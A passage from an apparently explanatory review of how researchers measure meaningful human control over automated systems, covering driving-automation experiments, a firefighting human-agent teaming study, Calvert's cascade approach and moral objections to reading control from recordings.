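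However, the count gives every item the same weight, so checking the oil counts as much as steering. It describes what drivers are supposed to do, not what they do, and Heikoop and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested it empirically. It also cannot distinguish the two modes at Delft, because both represent Level 2 and would get the same numbers.

The list is still useful despite these objections, since researchers need something like it to decide what a knowledge test should cover. But the objections weaken the broader conclusion that today's levels of automation fail the tracking condition, because researchers have to measure what drivers can provide before they can show that a car requires more.

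### Objective scores in a firefighting simulation

In a 2024 expert study, Verhagen and colleagues proposed combining ratings with objective measures, because people's own impressions of control may be wrong. The experiment that measured control in a firefighting game came a year later, and Verhagen (2026), in *Transparent and Explainable Agents for Human-Agent Teaming*, presents it as an application of the method developed with the experts. George and colleagues mistakenly describe the 2024 study as having measured control in that game.

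In that experiment, from *Agent Allocation of Moral Decisions in Human-Agent Teams* (Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman, 2025), 72 people supervised two artificial agents that searched burning offices for victims. The agents estimated each decision's moral sensitivity on a scale from 0 to 6. One agent left decisions above 3.5 to the human, and the more autonomous one left only those above 5. Participants could always take a decision back or give it to the agent.

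The researchers scored five things:

- how much control participants felt they had
- how well they knew the situation
- how well they understood the agent
- how often they handled the agent's allocation of decisions correctly
- how responsible they felt

The overall score for meaningful human control was the lowest of the five scores, each converted to a scale from 0 to 1. Scores were significantly higher with the less autonomous agent (p < 0.05).

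This improves considerably on relying on ratings alone, but the objective part has a problem similar to the one with reaction time at Delft. The researchers considered 4.2 the right threshold for leaving a decision to a human. With the more autonomous agent, participants could lose points by failing to take back decisions between 4.2 and 5. The less autonomous agent had already given them those decisions, so they could not make this mistake. Handling of the allocations determined the overall score in 19% of cases with the more autonomous agent, but in only 1% with the less autonomous one.

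An agent that makes this mistake impossible arguably does give people better control, but that follows from the thresholds in its design and can be shown without an experiment. Testing whether people also supervised the less autonomous agent better would require comparing decisions on which they could make the same mistakes with both agents.

Using the lowest score treats each component as necessary, so a strong sense of responsibility cannot make up for ignorance of what the agent is doing. But it also assumes that 0.5 on a knowledge test is equivalent to 0.5 on a rating of felt control. Understanding of the agent was the lowest score in 39% of cases, more often than any other component. This could mean that participants understood the agent poorly or that the questions were hard.

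Using the lowest component score as the overall score can also hide improvements. If someone scores 0.4 for felt control and 0.5 for understanding, raising their understanding to 0.9 leaves the overall score at 0.4. This may help explain why the type of explanation the agents gave had no significant effect on the overall score in the experiment (p = 0.17). Participants did take more decisions back when the agents explained the possible consequences of a decision than when they gave other kinds of explanation. The experts had already recommended looking at every component score, which would reveal such changes.

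People may also fail to notice a large difference in autonomy. The less autonomous agent left 71% of decisions to humans and the more autonomous one left 19%, but only 53% of participants noticed that the agents differed. Researchers who rely only on ratings could therefore miss a change in authority that is obvious from the system's records.

### People further from the steering wheel

All these experiments focus on the person using the machine. Calvert (2025), in *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, proposes a framework that applies to any autonomous system and also includes people further from the machine, such as designers, regulators and society at large. Calvert criticises an earlier framework for autonomous weapons because it considers only the operator, although many other people influence the weapon.

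In driving, these more distant people exercise control by changing the system over time. A manufacturer that receives reports of missed motorcycles can improve the detector or stop the system from operating on certain roads. Two cars could therefore be identical in a one-hour simulator experiment and still differ greatly in human control if only one manufacturer acts on such reports. A null result in the drivers' behaviour would not be evidence against that difference.

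A sceptic could object that when so many people are involved, there will always be someone who appears to be in control. The tracing condition limits this, because at least one person must both understand the system and be aware of their responsibility. Calvert describes a method, called the cascade approach, that evaluates how far each person can exert meaningful control. It scores the following aspects in order, and no score can be higher than the one before it:

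1. how much operational control people and the machine exert
2. how involved the person is
3. how well the person understands the system and can interact with it
4. how well the person understands their moral responsibility

Under this method, someone who is strong on only one of the last two aspects gets a low final score. The scores are expert judgements, and most experts in the focus group thought that how to apply the method depends on context. The method is better suited to finding weak links in a particular system than to proving that the system is under meaningful human control.

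### Combining behaviour and ratings

George and colleagues recommend recording what drivers do and what they experience in the same runs. Researchers start with a situation in which the driver and the automation may have conflicting reasons. They then choose the relevant properties of meaningful human control, write questions about them and select behavioural measures that should relate to the answers. After the experiment, they can use drivers' comments to improve the questions and the measures. George and colleagues suggest that manufacturers could use such experiments during design and submit the results to regulators as part of a safety case.

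Neither the ratings nor most of the behavioural measures have been shown to reflect actual control. Both may be wrong even when they agree, and a disagreement between them does not show which to believe. For instance, when drivers who reacted later reported more control, the ratings might have been misleading or reaction time might have been a poor measure of control.

George and colleagues state that feeling in control does not show that the conditions for meaningful human control are met, and they present their work as a first attempt at a method. Disagreement between the two kinds of data is still useful because it shows where researchers need independent evidence, such as a test of whether the driver could have prevented the collision.

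They also propose studying situations in which the automation is right and the driver is wrong, for example when the car detects a vehicle in the driver's blind spot. This would be an important addition because at Delft the automation always caused the danger, which gave an advantage to a mode that made it easy to override the car. In a blind-spot experiment, the same easy override could let the driver cause a collision. A measure of meaningful human control should therefore not depend only on whether the car does what the driver wants.

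### Whether recordings can settle a moral question

The most fundamental objection is that meaningful human control is a moral standard, and no recording of steering can show whether it would be fair to hold someone responsible. It applies to tracking as well as tracing. Verhagen and colleagues' 2024 paper describes the criticism that earlier attempts to put the tracking condition into practice relied on people's motivating reasons, the mental states that lead them to act. Responsibility depends instead on normative reasons, the facts that count for or against an action.

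The motorcyclist's presence on the road is a normative reason not to turn, whereas a driver's wish to overtake quickly is only a motivating reason. Torque conflict can show that the driver wanted to steer differently from the automation, but it would be just as high if a careless driver were steering towards the motorcyclist and the automation were steering away.

*Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* (2025) argues that even the right reasons may not determine a single correct action. A driver may have good reasons to give the motorcyclist more room and equally good reasons to stay further from oncoming traffic. If drivers choose one path in haptic shared control and another in traded control, both modes may be responding to the relevant reasons. The resulting difference in trajectory deviation would not show that either mode was worse.

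Given these arguments, meaningful human control cannot be read directly from a recording. Recordings still matter because the moral standard has factual conditions, and recordings can help establish whether they are met. If the data show that no driver could have turned the wheel in time, then the driver lacked the ability to prevent the collision, whatever one's view of responsibility.

There is no agreed minimum for meaningful human control. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues set none for their four properties, and the experts on firefighting robots opposed setting one for the cascade score. These experts considered the scores too subjective for a cut-off and preferred to aim for the highest score possible. Researchers comparing two designs can follow that advice, but a regulator who has to approve or reject a single car still needs to decide how much control is enough.
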